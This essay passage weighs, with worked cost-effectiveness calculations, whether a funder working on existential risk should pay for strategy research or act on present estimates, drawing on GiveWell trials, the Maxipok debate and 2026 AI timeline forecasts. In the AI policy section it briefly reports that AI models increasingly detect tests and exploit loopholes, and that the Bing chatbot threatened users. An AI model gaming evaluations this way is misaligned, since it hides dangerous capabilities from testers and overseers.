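In one of its worked cases, a health funder pays about $1,000 for each disability-adjusted life year (DALY) it averts. A DALY is a year of healthy life lost to illness or early death. The researchers hope to move the funder to a programme that averts a DALY for $100. The other inputs are:

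| Input | Value |
|---|---|
| Chance that the report recommends a change | 90% |
| Chance that the funder then follows it | 30% |
| Years before the funder would have changed anyway | 1 |
| Staff on the project | 2.5 full-time, for 8 weeks |
| Time spent finding the funder | A quarter of a staff-year |
| Cost of a staff-year | $181,000 |
| Chance that the recommendation is right | 99% |

The project costs about $115,000. It has a 27 per cent chance (0.9 × 0.3) of changing the funder's grants, and the expected amount moved is about $257,000, which implies that the funder could redirect about $950,000 a year. The $257,000 would avert about 257 DALYs at the old cost per DALY and 2,565 at the new one. After allowing for the 1 per cent chance that the recommendation is wrong, the expected gain is about 2,262 DALYs, so the research averts a DALY for about $50.

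The research therefore does about twice as much good per dollar as a donation to the programme it recommends. But the advantage would disappear if the chance that the funder follows the report were 15 per cent instead of 30. Rethink Priorities acknowledges that this chance is very hard to estimate, as is the number of years before the funder would have changed anyway.

The model also suggests that researchers shouldn't work only with the most careful funders. In an example from animal welfare, research that moves a funder from $20 to $10 per DALY costs $1.64 for each DALY averted. Moving another funder from $6 to $5 costs $2.46, even though that funder ends up spending its money better. If the same holds for existential risk, improving a wasteful government programme could do more good than refining a careful foundation's plans, as long as the government acts on the research.

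Rethink Priorities lists several things the model leaves out. A funder may have to pay to close old programmes and find new partners. Researchers also tend to find the best opportunities first, so later reports will probably redirect less money. And the better a funder's grants already are, the harder it is to find better ones.

### What GiveWell learns from trials

GiveWell, which looks for highly cost-effective charities and directs donations to them, explicitly models the value of information in many of its grants. *Valuing Information as a Philanthropic Funder* (Brown, Salisbury and Ball, 2025) reports that GiveWell directs about $10 million a year to new randomised controlled trials, in which researchers decide by lot which people or places receive a programme and then compare the results. Trials are only part of its spending on learning. In 2025, GiveWell made 18 grants, worth about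 $39 million in total, to inform later funding decisions.

Brown, in *How does research affect philanthropy?*, gives an example of such an estimate. Suppose a trial costs $2 million and has a 30 per cent chance of a positive result, which would lead GiveWell to move $10 million a year to the programme for ten years. Each of those dollars would do 11 times as much good as a dollar given in cash to poor people, compared with 10 times for GiveWell's next best option. The improvement is small, but it applies to $100 million. Brown estimates that the money spent on the trial does about 12 times as much good as cash, after discounting later benefits.

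The trial is worth funding, but only by a small margin, because GiveWell's alternative does 10 times as much good as cash. If the chance of a positive result were 25 per cent instead of 30, the trial would be hardly any better than an ordinary grant.

Two trials changed GiveWell's grants in opposite directions. New Incentives gives families in northern Nigeria cash when they have their children vaccinated. GiveWell made a $4 million grant for a trial covering 167 clinics, which found that the effect on the share of fully vaccinated children was 1.7 times GiveWell's previous best guess. GiveWell has since directed more than $100 million to the programme. It also put $250,000 towards a trial of No Lean Season, which encouraged people to migrate for seasonal work. Earlier trials had found that the programme increased migration by 22 to 40 percentage points. The new trial found no effect in 2017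 and an increase of 12 points in 2018, which roughly halved the programme's estimated cost-effectiveness. Brown thinks GiveWell would probably have directed $5 million a year to it without the trial.

### Risks that nobody can put on trial

The foundation could apply part of Brown's method. It knows what a study would cost, how much money it has left and roughly how long its plans will last. But it would struggle to estimate how likely the study is to change its plans and how much better the new plans would be. GiveWell can estimate both from earlier trials of similar programmes, and can check afterwards how many children were vaccinated. There is only one world, so no trial can compare extinction rates with and without a pandemic treaty.

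A trial can still test part of a measure against existential risk. For example, researchers could find out whether better ventilation reduces infections in offices, or whether people can live on a stockpiled diet for months. This would help the foundation choose between two measures against the same pandemic, because the unknown probability of the pandemic affects both equally. It would help much less in choosing between work on pandemics and work on nuclear war. If the probability of an engineered pandemic is uncertain by a factor of 100, a precise estimate of how much ventilation reduces infections would leave that comparison nearly as uncertain as before.

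Although several trials had supported the No Lean Season programme, the estimates were still far too high. Estimates for existential risks may be even further off because they have much less evidence behind them, so the foundation has more to gain from a good study. But the foundation's study could be just as wrong, and there may never be a later trial to correct it.

Questions about what to value are easier to study without a catastrophe. In 2019, GiveWell treated preventing the death of a child under five as 47 times as valuable as doubling one person's consumption for a year. A survey of people like those its programmes help then gave values of 143 and 318, depending on the method. In 2020, GiveWell raised its own figure to 100. A change like this can affect how every programme that saves children's lives compares with every programme that raises incomes.

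### Whether likely futures are either very good or nearly worthless

A similar question, about how valuable the likely futures are, could change what the foundation funds. If nearly all of them are either very good or close to worthless, a funder who cares about the long run can concentrate on avoiding existential catastrophe. If many fall in between, improving the futures in which humanity survives could matter just as much.

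Bostrom suggests, as a rule of thumb, maximising the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. He calls this rule Maxipok. MacAskill and Assadi (2026), in *Beyond Existential Risk*, argue against it in a paper published by the research organisation Forethought. Let *P* be the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe and *K* the expected value of the future if humanity avoids it. If a catastrophe leaves a future worth nothing, the gain from an action is:

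(*P* after − *P* before) × *K* before + *P* after × (*K* after − *K* before)

The first part is the gain from making a catastrophe less likely, and the second is the gain from making the future better if there is no catastrophe.

MacAskill and Assadi illustrate the difference with an example in which terrorists with advanced biological weapons create a 1 per cent risk of extinction. A strong world government would remove the risk, but it would also lock in more authoritarian control, making all later civilisation 5 per cent less valuable. If *K* is initially 1, the first part of the gain is 0.01 × 1 = 0.01 and the second is 1 × (−0.05) = −0.05. The world government therefore lowers the expected value of the future by 0.04, but someone following Maxipok would still choose it because they would consider only the first part.

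This can't happen if every likely future is either very good or nearly worthless, because no action could then make a good future 5 per cent worse. MacAskill and Assadi call this view Dichotomy and consider three arguments for it.

One objection is that any reasonably good civilisation will eventually reach something close to the best possible future. One reply is that a dictator with permanent power might learn what is good and not care, or might avoid learning it. Another objection is that value has a low upper limit, so a happy and free society of a hundred billion people is already close to the best possible. The reply is that there seems to be no similar limit on how bad things can get, so futures could still vary widely in value.

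The remaining argument is that the best uses of resources may be at least a thousand times better than nearly all the other likely uses. Any future that didn't aim for exactly the right thing would then be nearly worthless by comparison. MacAskill and Assadi are agnostic about this and call for more research. Their evidence is thin. In one survey, more than half of respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. But perceived brightness and loudness grow only with the logarithm of the physical stimulus, which suggests that experiences vary less than this. Neither finding is much evidence about what minds in the far future could experience.

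MacAskill and Assadi think Dichotomy is probably false even if the best uses of resources are that much better. Different groups might divide up space, for instance, and only some might use their share well. The total value could then fall anywhere between nearly nothing and the maximum. A commenter on the summary of the paper, *Against Maxipok*, replies that this depends on the number of groups. If there are very many, their differences average out and most futures have a similar total value, so the main task would be to survive until the division.

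Improving the future also requires changes that last. MacAskill and Assadi think values or institutions are at least as likely to become permanently fixed this century as humanity is to go extinct. AI systems could, for example, enforce a constitution indefinitely. MacAskill and Assadi recommend that funders work on any decision that could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1 per cent, including decisions about the rights of digital beings and the ownership of resources in space. If the foundation agreed, it could compare work on these decisions with work on pandemics, nuclear war and AI safety.

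It is less clear how much money the foundation should move because of this. Another commenter suggests that most permanent mistakes of this kind would leave the future less than a tenth as good as it could have been. If so, they already count as existential catastrophes, and Bostrom's rule, Maxipok, covers them. The same commenter points out that Maxipok could still be the best rule available even if it sometimes gives the wrong answer. To change the foundation's budget, somebody would have to show that actual projects on space or digital rights achieve more than the work they would replace.

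### Whether researchers have already found the important ideas

In the discussion of Rozendal and colleagues' article, a commenter they call Max is skeptical of strategy research. He is very probably the researcher Max Daniel, who later asked a closely related question on the same forum. He argues that this kind of work can reliably find few further crucial considerations (ideas that would overturn a plan rather than adjust it). Given how much work people had already done, he would have expected more useful results from the previous five years. He has little hope for outside researchers who consider in the abstract how to divide money between risks, but he is more optimistic about work that collects missing data or helps a particular funder with a decision.

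In its reply, Convergence conceded that outside researchers could easily waste their time on the whole allocation problem, but thought they might still make progress on smaller questions that feed into it. It also accepted that strategy research needs some data and knowledge of tactics, though less than Max thought. The idea of existential risk reduction itself came from research, and Convergence hoped that similar work, done somewhat differently, could produce more ideas of that kind.

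The S-curve can't settle this disagreement, because research is slow at both ends. Max could take a lack of recent results as a sign that the field is in its late phase, while Rozendal and colleagues could say that it is still in its early phase and needs more time.

The two sides did agree on a test. Max said Convergence could prove him wrong by producing valuable strategy research within the next few years. Convergence accepted, but added that foundational research may take time to prove useful. Neither side defined "valuable" or set a date, so it is hard to say who was right. Convergence later published its long list of crucial questions and *Four components of strategy research*, which breaks the work into parts such as mapping the space of possibilities. Both publications organise questions rather than answer them. Rozendal and colleagues expect this from the early phase, but it is not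 the kind of result that would prove Max wrong.

Later evidence gives Max some support. Daniel (2020), in *What are novel major insights from longtermist macrostrategy or global priorities research*, asked for important ideas discovered since 2015. He set a high standard, citing earlier ideas such as longtermism itself and the claim that human activity is more likely than nature to cause extinction. One answer was that nothing since 2015 had met that standard, although many smaller insights were valuable. A later essay, *Are longtermist ideas getting harder to find*, searched the collection *Essays on Longtermism* for new ideas that could significantly change what people should do, and found surprisingly few.

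This evidence is limited, since one collection of academic essays may be a poor place to look for advice to funders. *Beyond Existential Risk* is not a clear counterexample either. It could change priorities if it is right, but its main dispute goes back at least to 2013, when Nick Beckstead published a proposed adjustment to Bostrom's argument and Bostrom replied.

Even if Max is right, the foundation may have good reasons to pay for a study. A study can change the foundation's grants without discovering anything new, by improving the estimates used in a comparison that others have already described. The objection is much stronger against funding a general search for ideas that would overturn everyone's plans.

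### Dangerous information, confusion and waste

Rozendal and colleagues accept that strategy research can do harm. One danger is an information hazard, a risk that comes from discovering or spreading true information. Researchers who map possible catastrophes may think of a new one, and publishing it could give someone the idea of causing it. A published plan can also help people with opposing goals block it. Rozendal and colleagues generally advise against naming such conflicts in public unless the other side already knows about them.

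A funder comparing risks needs fewer dangerous details than a laboratory working on a countermeasure. The funder needs to know roughly how likely an engineered pandemic is, but not how to make one. Yet readers can't properly check the probability without knowing why the researchers think it is high. Fewer funders will trust a study that leaves out those reasons, and fewer will see one that is kept private. Secrecy therefore reduces how much money a study can redirect, and redirecting money is a large part of the case for paying for the study.

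Strategy research can also confuse people. Bad studies make good ones harder to find. Researchers may exaggerate how little anyone knows, and then careful people hold back while less careful people go ahead. People campaigning for more study are especially likely to exaggerate this, since they have to persuade others that too little is known to act yet.

Rozendal and colleagues also think it very likely that some projects will waste money and talent. They advise donors to accept failures for the sake of a few large successes, and to evaluate research organisations so that they can learn from the results. But it is hard to tell which projects succeeded, even afterwards, because few later decisions can be traced to a single study. GiveWell, though, can point to more than $100 million in grants that followed a $4 million trial. Companies can judge their strategies by their profits, but Rozendal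 and colleagues admit that organisations working on existential risk have no comparable measure.

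## The case for acting on present estimates

Even when a study is worth funding, the foundation may have good reason not to wait for its results. It may already know enough to make its next grant, it may learn more from running a project than from commissioning a report, and the hazard may arrive before the study is finished.

### When the next grant is already clear

Suppose a foundation's staff agree that AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war are the leading risks, and that a particular vaccine programme should get the next $5 million. If no likely finding would change their decision about that grant, they have no reason to wait for a study before making it.

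The staff don't have to be certain for this argument to work. In the two-risk example, the foundation was 60 per cent confident that the facts favoured A. If it were more confident, a finding for B might not be enough to change its choice:

| Accuracy of the study | Confidence in A above which the study is worthless |
|---|---|
| 90% | 89% |
| 80% | 78% |
| 70% | 67% |

At 70 per cent confidence, a study that is right 80 per cent of the time still has some value, but its break-even share is 7 per cent instead of 17.

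These thresholds only help a funder whose confidence is justified. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, Toby Ord (2014) imagines someone who thinks AI is the largest existential risk and spends a decade trying to make self-improving AI safer. That person might later find that another risk mattered more, that another part of the AI problem mattered more, that mainstream researchers would have done the work anyway, or that regulation was the better approach. A funder who knows which risks are largest can still make the last three mistakes, so the case for acting on present estimates is weaker for choosing measures than for choosing risks.

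Forecasts of AI show that a funder's information can change a lot without changing which risk the funder should put first. In 2014, Ord cited a survey of 174 experts whose median date for an even chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040. Later, the average forecast on the prediction site Metaculus fell from about 50 years away to about 5 within five years. Funders who had put AI last because it seemed half a century away then had reason to change their priorities, but those who already put it first did not.

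Returns also diminish, so the staff can be sure about the next grant without knowing how to spend the rest of the budget. They could make the vaccine grant now and still have good reason to pay for a study of where the last $50 million should go.

### Learning from projects

A commenter on Ord's paper wrote in 2014 that concrete research can teach things that no amount of abstract theorising would. The commenter compared such research to agile software development, in which programmers try something, see how it works and decide what to do next.

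The two-risk example shows how this could achieve more with the same money. A study that costs 20 per cent of the budget and is right 80 per cent of the time isn't worth buying, because the foundation can expect only 0.8 × 7.68 = 6.14 from the rest of its money, compared with 6.4 if it funds A straight away. If the foundation instead spends that 20 per cent on a first round of projects against A and learns just as much from them, the projects add 0.2 × 6.4 = 1.28, for a total of 7.42. Even if it learned nothing, it would still get 6.4, because it would spend the rest of the budget on A too.

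Projects rarely teach the same things as studies, though. A vaccine programme can show whether laboratories deliver on time and what a dose costs, but neither it nor a ventilation trial can show how likely an engineered pandemic is. If no pandemic happens for ten years, the foundation can't tell whether its work prevented one or whether none would have happened anyway. A long run without disaster can also mislead people. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, point out that the space shuttle Challenger had nine successful launches before the one that destroyed it, and that those successes helped lead engineers to neglect safety warnings.

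People can also discover new measures while trying to solve a problem. In a July 2026 interview with Wiblin, Ord said that the United States and the Soviet Union wanted to reduce their nuclear bombers but needed to prove to each other that they had. Eventually somebody suggested sawing the planes in half on the runway and pulling the halves apart, where the other side's spy planes could see them. This was realistic only once both governments were willing to destroy planes they had already built. Ord tells the story to criticise people who dismiss verifying an AI treaty after less than a day's thought, so it supports long study as well as practical experience.

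The main objection to learning from projects is that uninformed action can do lasting harm. If the campaign described earlier leads a government to start a military programme, ending the campaign won't end the programme. Suppose the first round of projects might permanently halve what the foundation's remaining money can achieve, perhaps because officials stop listening to the foundation. The projects would still be better than an equally informative study at the same price, as long as the chance of this harm was below 42 per cent.

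But the harm may affect other funders too. Suppose they spend ten times as much as the foundation and achieve as much per dollar as it would by funding A, and that the harm would halve their results as well. The projects would then be worse than the study if the chance of harm were above about 4 per cent. A funder can safely learn from a failed trial of office ventilation, because the damage is small and local. It has much more reason to study the likely effects before running a publicity campaign or approaching a government.

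### What a delay costs

The break-even shares calculated so far assume that the foundation's money can achieve as much after the study as before. Suppose instead that it can achieve 10 per cent less after the wait for the 80 per cent study. The expected result after the study then falls from 7.68 to 0.9 × 7.68 = 6.91. The break-even share *s* now satisfies (1 − *s*) × 6.91 = 6.4, so it falls from 17 per cent to 7 per cent.

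If waiting loses about 17 per cent, the expected result after the study is 6.4, the same as acting immediately. If the loss is any larger, the foundation should not wait for the study, even if it is free.

More accurate studies can justify longer delays:

| Loss from waiting | 100% accurate | 90% accurate | 80% accurate | 70% accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 24% | 17% | 7.5% |
| 5% | 27% | 20% | 12% | 3% |
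| 10% | 23% | 16% | 7% | Not worth having |
| 20% | 13% | 5% | Not worth having | Not worth having |

Each percentage in the table is a break-even share, assuming that the whole budget waits and that the delay affects both risks equally. If the delay affects only work on A, the 80 per cent study has a break-even share of 11 per cent at a 10 per cent loss, and a free study is worth waiting for only if the loss is below 26 per cent.

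Delaying action to study a risk loses value partly because the catastrophe may happen during the study. Work may also achieve less later because other people have already done the most useful parts. In *Broad Timelines*, Ord (2026) expects AI safety and governance to be less neglected in future, and thinks that in some cases this is a stronger reason for direct work now than the chance that AI arrives too soon.

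### How the cost depends on AI timelines

For AI, the loss from waiting depends heavily on when the funder expects "transformative AI". In *Broad Timelines*, Ord uses this term for AI that could take over the world if its goals were wrong and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median date is 2038, with an 80 per cent interval of 3 to 100 years. He puts the chance of such AI within five years at about one in five. A book that needs five years to have an effect therefore keeps about 80 per cent of the value it would have with no deadline.

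The same reasoning applies to a study. If the AI milestone has the same chance of arriving each year until it does, and the foundation's money achieves nothing afterwards, then on Ord's forecast a two-year wait loses about 9 per cent.

Other forecasts from 2026 give very different answers. In June, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reported a survey about artificial general intelligence (AGI). The survey defined AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median date is 2050, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039.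 Multiplying the two probabilities gives roughly a 20 per cent chance by 2039.

In August, three members of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published much earlier dates for a different milestone. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) forecasts when there will be an "automated coder", an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Brendan Halstead's model gave a 70 per cent chance by January 2030, which he lowered to 60 per cent because he thought the model was overconfident.

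By November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expected faster progress than before. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, they all forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows AI progress substantially. A company with such AI would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. They changed their forecast after METR, which measures AI capabilities, estimated that the AI company Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the acceleration. They published quickly and warned that their modelling might contain errors, but thought these were very unlikely to undermine their main conclusions.

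The table shows what these forecasts would mean for the 80 per cent study:

| Forecast | Probability used | Loss from a two-year wait | Break-even share | Longest worthwhile wait for a free study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, AGI | 20% by 2039 | 3% | 14% | About 11 years |
| *Broad Timelines*, transformative AI | 20% in 5 years | 9% | 9% | About 4 years |
| *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Halstead's automated coder | 60% by January 2030 | 42% | Not worth having | About 8 months |
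| Lifland and colleagues, superhuman AI researcher | At least 50% by the end of 2027 | At least 70% | Not worth having | Under 4 months |

The last two rows probably overstate the loss from waiting. An automated coder could exist for years before AI becomes able to cause a catastrophe, and the foundation's money could still do some good in that time. The two organizations also asked different questions. The AI Futures Project forecasts what will happen if AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, whereas the Forecasting Research Institute asked when most of its panel would agree that a demanding standard had been met. This difference explains some of the gap between the forecasts, but it is hard to believe that it explains all of it.

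Recent experience counts against the slower forecasts. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared earlier predictions with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters, people with the best records in predicting geopolitical events, had underestimated AI progress most. Experts had underestimated it less, and leaders of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic.

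The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel of experts how long a software task an AI could complete 80 per cent of the time by the end of 2026, with length measured by the time a human expert would need. The median answer was 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed in May, METR had already measured an AI at 3 hours and 6 minutes. This is a reason to expect earlier dates than the panel does, but an error of a few months doesn't show how wrong the panel is about 2050.

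The faster forecasts have been unstable too. According to FutureSearch, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project moved their dates later during 2025 and earlier again in 2026. Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in a single update, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). A foundation that based its plans on his latest median would have had to change them several times.

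The foundation can instead average the losses from different forecasts. If it divides its confidence between Halstead's forecast and the Forecasting Research Institute's, and gives Halstead's more than about 35 per cent of the weight, it shouldn't wait two years for an 80 per cent study, even a free one. It could still wait six months for a study that cost less than about 5 per cent of the budget, even if it relied on Halstead's forecast alone. Shortening the study may therefore matter more than making it cheaper. On the November forecast, though, even six months is too long.

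Waiting for the timelines to become clear is unlikely to help. In *Broad Timelines*, Ord argues that the uncertainty will probably remain until transformative AI is about to arrive, leaving time only for hasty and blunt measures. He compares a policymaker who picks a convenient timeline to a mayor who hears that the nearby volcano has a 20 per cent chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't.

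### Slowing the hazard down

Slowing AI development would reduce the loss from waiting for a study. If a treaty halved the yearly chance of transformative AI in Ord's forecast, the loss from a two-year study would fall from about 9 per cent to 4 per cent, and its break-even share would rise from 9 per cent to 13 per cent. On Halstead's forecast, the yearly chance would have to fall to about a third of its present level before a free two-year study was worth waiting for.

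This gives the foundation another reason to consider funding work on slowing AI. Such work could reduce the risk directly and also give funders and governments time to learn before they make other decisions. But the foundation would have to choose it on present estimates, and it could go wrong. Ord told Wiblin that he favours a moratorium on superintelligence that would last until society finds a compelling case for lifting it. He accepts that a moratorium could provoke a backlash, let computing power accumulate, or leave many developers just below the permitted limit and ready to race when it ends. A more dangerous period would then follow. But he thinks a long moratorium could also become normal and easier to maintain.

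### Which work should come early

The delay calculation treats money spent later as less useful, but some work is more useful later. In his 2014 paper, Ord discusses five factors that affect when people should do different kinds of work on existential risk.

The reason to wait is nearsightedness, meaning that the further away a threat is, the harder it is to tell what form it will take, how likely it is and what would help against it. People who work on it later have better information and are less likely to solve the wrong problem. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research in 2014 had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later.

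Priorities research is mostly course setting, which means finding out whether people are heading in the wrong direction and helping them change. Ord gives the example of a movement that trains specialists for one risk when it should be building more general skills. Course setting is more valuable early because more of the later effort benefits from it.

Self-improvement also has more value early, because people and organisations have longer to use what they gain. A student gets more from a degree at 20 than at 60. A charity that learns to raise $1 million a year instead of $10,000 benefits every year afterwards. Ord counts lasting political influence as self-improvement if it takes little effort to maintain.

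Growth means using labour or money now to have more of it later. Money in a bank or the stock market might buy twice as much labour after two or three decades. Recruiting people can work much faster, because some recruits will recruit others. Ord thought that one early hour of this work might produce a hundred hours later. The growth slows once the most interested people have joined. Growing too quickly can also change a movement's values or make it more likely to collapse.

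Serial depth is the number of stages that people must complete one after another. No matter how many builders work on a skyscraper, they can't put up the tenth floor before the ninth. If a safety problem requires a long sequence of discoveries, researchers may have to start well before the hazard arrives. Ord was least sure about this factor. He didn't know how many years such work needs, and the examples he knew from business covered a couple of years at most.

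Ord later added another reason for early direct work, which he credits to Owen Cotton-Barratt. Nobody knows when the hazard will arrive, and the amount of safety work per year is likely to grow. If the hazard comes early, few people will have worked on it, so each additional person makes a larger difference. Early direct work is therefore more valuable than one would estimate from the average arrival date alone.

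### After Ord's decade

In 2014, Ord concluded that people should do more course setting, self-improvement and growth over the next decade, and more research on specific risks in the decades after that. At the time, this supported studying priorities before acting. But that decade ended in 2024, and the same reasoning now gives more support to direct work on AI.

The nearsightedness objection is weaker than it was. Ord notes in *Broad Timelines* that neither large language models nor the transformer, the design behind them, existed nine years before he wrote it. In 2014, a researcher trying to make AI safe had to guess what kind of system it would be. Researchers can now test the systems that companies sell, though if transformative AI is still ten years away, its design may be different from theirs. Course setting also has less time to produce results, especially if the AI Futures Project's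 forecasts are right.

Ord suspects that people working on transformative AI undervalue projects that take five years or more, and he doesn't think everyone should switch to short ones. If someone's best option would take five to ten years to pay off, he guesses that it would still be the best about half the time after accounting for AI timelines. His evidence includes the field of AI governance, which Allan Dafoe was trying to establish ten years ago and which now has hundreds of practitioners. It also includes Giving What We Can, an organisation Ord co-founded that encourages people to donate to effective charities. More than 10,000 people have joined it since 2009. Ord selected these successes, and two of them involve him or people he knows, so they show that such projects can succeed but not how often they do.

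Nobody seems to have tested whether the decade's work was well divided. In January 2026, an EA Forum moderator drew attention to Ord's paper again and asked whether people should have invested more in community growth and less in research. One commenter replied that the movement still lacked the talent and power to deal with big problems, but was hesitant because the movement's growth had been a marked success. There were only a few replies, and the moderator didn't separate research on priorities from research on particular risks.

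The schedule is also hard to apply to other risks. Nuclear weapons have existed for decades and a war could happen in any year, so even in 2014 a funder had little reason to wait to see what form the threat would take. Future pandemic technology is harder to predict, so a funder who waits could learn more about engineered pandemics than about nuclear war.

### The evidence dilemma in AI policy

Governments face a similar choice when they decide whether to regulate AI before its risks are well understood. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls this the "evidence dilemma". AI improves quickly, but evidence about its risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Acting too early may entrench measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm.

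Waiting may not bring better evidence. Bengio and colleagues report that AI models now more often detect tests and exploit loopholes in them, so testers could miss dangerous capabilities. In the two-risk example, lowering the study's accuracy from 80 to 70 per cent reduces its break-even share about as much as a 10 per cent loss from delay.

Some politicians and researchers want strong evidence before governments impose strict rules, and Casper and colleagues quote several of them. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed an AI safety bill in 2024 and said that regulation must rest on "empirical evidence and science". Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in their book *AI Snake Oil*, write that estimating the probability of AGI risk isn't meaningful because there are no past data to calibrate the predictions. Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors say, more narrowly, that a risk should meet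 a high standard of evidence if policymakers want to respond with "highly committal policy".

Casper and colleagues agree that evidence is essential, but argue that the available evidence is biased. Companies choose what to disclose. For example, Microsoft never published a report explaining why its Bing chatbot threatened some users in 2023. Researchers also learn more about harms that are easy to measure or have happened before. A government that requires firm evidence before acting will therefore tend to neglect new or hard-to-study risks, which include most existential risks.

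They also point out that industries have used calls for more evidence to delay rules on tobacco, acid rain, ozone depletion and climate change. This history is a good reason to be suspicious when a company asks for more research, but it doesn't show how often such requests are wrong, because all four hazards turned out to be real. A fair test would also include feared hazards that turned out to be harmless, where waiting prevented a useless rule.

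Casper and colleagues distinguish between two kinds of regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers can do with their AI systems, for example by banning a certain use. Process regulation limits how they do it, for example by requiring them to register large systems or report serious incidents. They accept that limited knowledge can be a reason to postpone substantive regulation, but think it is a reason to adopt process regulation sooner, because governments can use it to get the missing evidence.

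They propose 15 such measures, including independent risk assessments, protection for whistleblowers and documentation of how a developer would shut a system down. By their count in February 2025, Britain and Canada had adopted only one, a government institute for studying AI. The European Union had adopted most, at least in part.

Companies might object that these rules are a burden and could lead to stricter ones. Casper and colleagues reply that the largest developers have already promised to do some of the most demanding things on the list. They add that if the information later persuades a government to regulate more strictly, that government will have acted on evidence, as supporters of evidence-based policy want. This answers the worry about stricter rules well. Their claim that the harm from requiring too many companies to register is "practically negligible" is less convincing, because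 they give no estimate of the cost.

The two sides disagree less than their language suggests. Bommasani and his co-authors also want a registry and incident reporting, although Casper and colleagues complain that Bommasani's group gives regulators no particular role in either. Casper, Bommasani and Kapoor were all in the writing group for Bengio and colleagues' report, which makes no specific policy recommendations.

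Process regulation is an unusual option for the foundation because a successful campaign for it would make companies produce much of the information that a study needs. That information would help most with questions about AI and would reveal little about how AI compares with nuclear war. It would also take time to arrive, since a legislature has to pass the rules and companies have to write the reports. There are probably many years for that if the Forecasting Research Institute's panel is right about AGI, but if the AI Futures Project's November forecast is right, a superhuman AI researcher may exist before the first reports arrive.

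## The case for dividing the effort

In most of the calculations so far, the foundation put all its money on one risk and either held the whole budget until a study was done or spent it all immediately. That is the best plan only if every dollar achieves as much as the one before. When returns diminish, the foundation usually does better by spreading its money over both risks, spending some now and holding some back.

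### The two-risk example with diminishing returns

Returns to spending on a risk are logarithmic if each doubling of the money spent reduces the probability of catastrophe by the same amount. *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) gives a reason to expect roughly this pattern when nobody knows how hard a problem is. If a solution is as likely to cost between $10 million and $100 million as between $100 million and $1 billion, each tenfold increase in spending adds about the same chance of success.

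If the foundation spends *a* on A and *b* on B, its expected result is now 6.4 × ln *a* + 4.4 × ln *b*, where ln is the natural logarithm. The next dollar adds 6.4 ÷ *a* if it goes to A and 4.4 ÷ *b* if it goes to B. The foundation should move money between the risks until these are equal, which happens with 59 per cent on A and 41 per cent on B. (The formula makes the first dollar infinitely valuable, so it works only for budgets well above zero.)

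With perfect information, the foundation would put 83 per cent on A if the facts favour A, and 89 per cent on B if they favour B. That raises the expected result by 2.8. A study that takes a share *s* of the budget shrinks both amounts by that share, which lowers the result by 10.8 × ln(1 ÷ (1 − *s*)), where 10.8 is 6.4 + 4.4. The loss equals the gain when *s* is 23 per cent, compared with 30 per cent in the original example. The study is worth less here because dividing the budget already reduces the harm from being wrong, since 41 per cent of the money is on B even without a study.

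| Accuracy of the study | Break-even share, constant returns | Break-even share, logarithmic returns |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 30% | 23% |
| 90% | 24% | 14% |
| 80% | 17% | 8% |
| 70% | 7.5% | 3% |
| 60% | 0% | 1% |

With logarithmic returns, the weakest study now has a little value, because the foundation can respond to its finding by moving a few per cent of the budget. A gets 65 per cent after one finding and 52 per cent after the other.

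The argument for spreading money applies to the total that all funders spend on the two risks, so a small funder may still be right to choose only one. Suppose other funders already spend $500 million on each. The best division of the combined $1.1 billion is still 59 to 41, or about $652 million on A. That is $152 million more than A already receives, so the foundation should put its entire $100 million into A. It then loses the insurance of funding both risks, and the break-even share for perfect information rises to about 32 per cent.

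### Holding back part of the money

A foundation that spreads its money doesn't have to hold all of it back until a study is finished. With the study that is right 80 per cent of the time, and again assuming that nobody else is funding either risk, the foundation would put 75 per cent on A if the finding favours A and 35 per cent if it favours B. Since A will get at least 35 per cent and B at least 25 per cent whatever the finding, the foundation can spend those shares, $60 million in total, on the day the study starts and hold back only $40 million.

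Suppose a dollar spent after the delay achieves only what 90 cents would achieve now. If the whole budget waits, the study isn't worth having even if it is free. If only the $40 million waits, the study is worth up to about 4 per cent of the budget, because the loss from delay is about 60 per cent smaller.

Some money is worth holding back even when delay causes a substantial loss. With logarithmic returns, the foundation should hold back its whole budget for a free 80 per cent study only if the delay loses less than about 8 per cent, but it should keep at least a small reserve unless the delay loses more than about 28 per cent. On Ord's forecast of transformative AI, a two-year wait loses about 9 per cent, so the foundation should hold back only part of its budget.

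A more accurate study justifies a larger reserve. If the study will provide perfect information, the foundation can safely commit only 11 per cent to A and 17 per cent to B beforehand, so it has to hold back $72 million until the results arrive.

Good projects must also be able to use the $60 million immediately. Since the foundation can't take the money back, it should first fund work that is unlikely to do lasting harm.

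### How large the study should be

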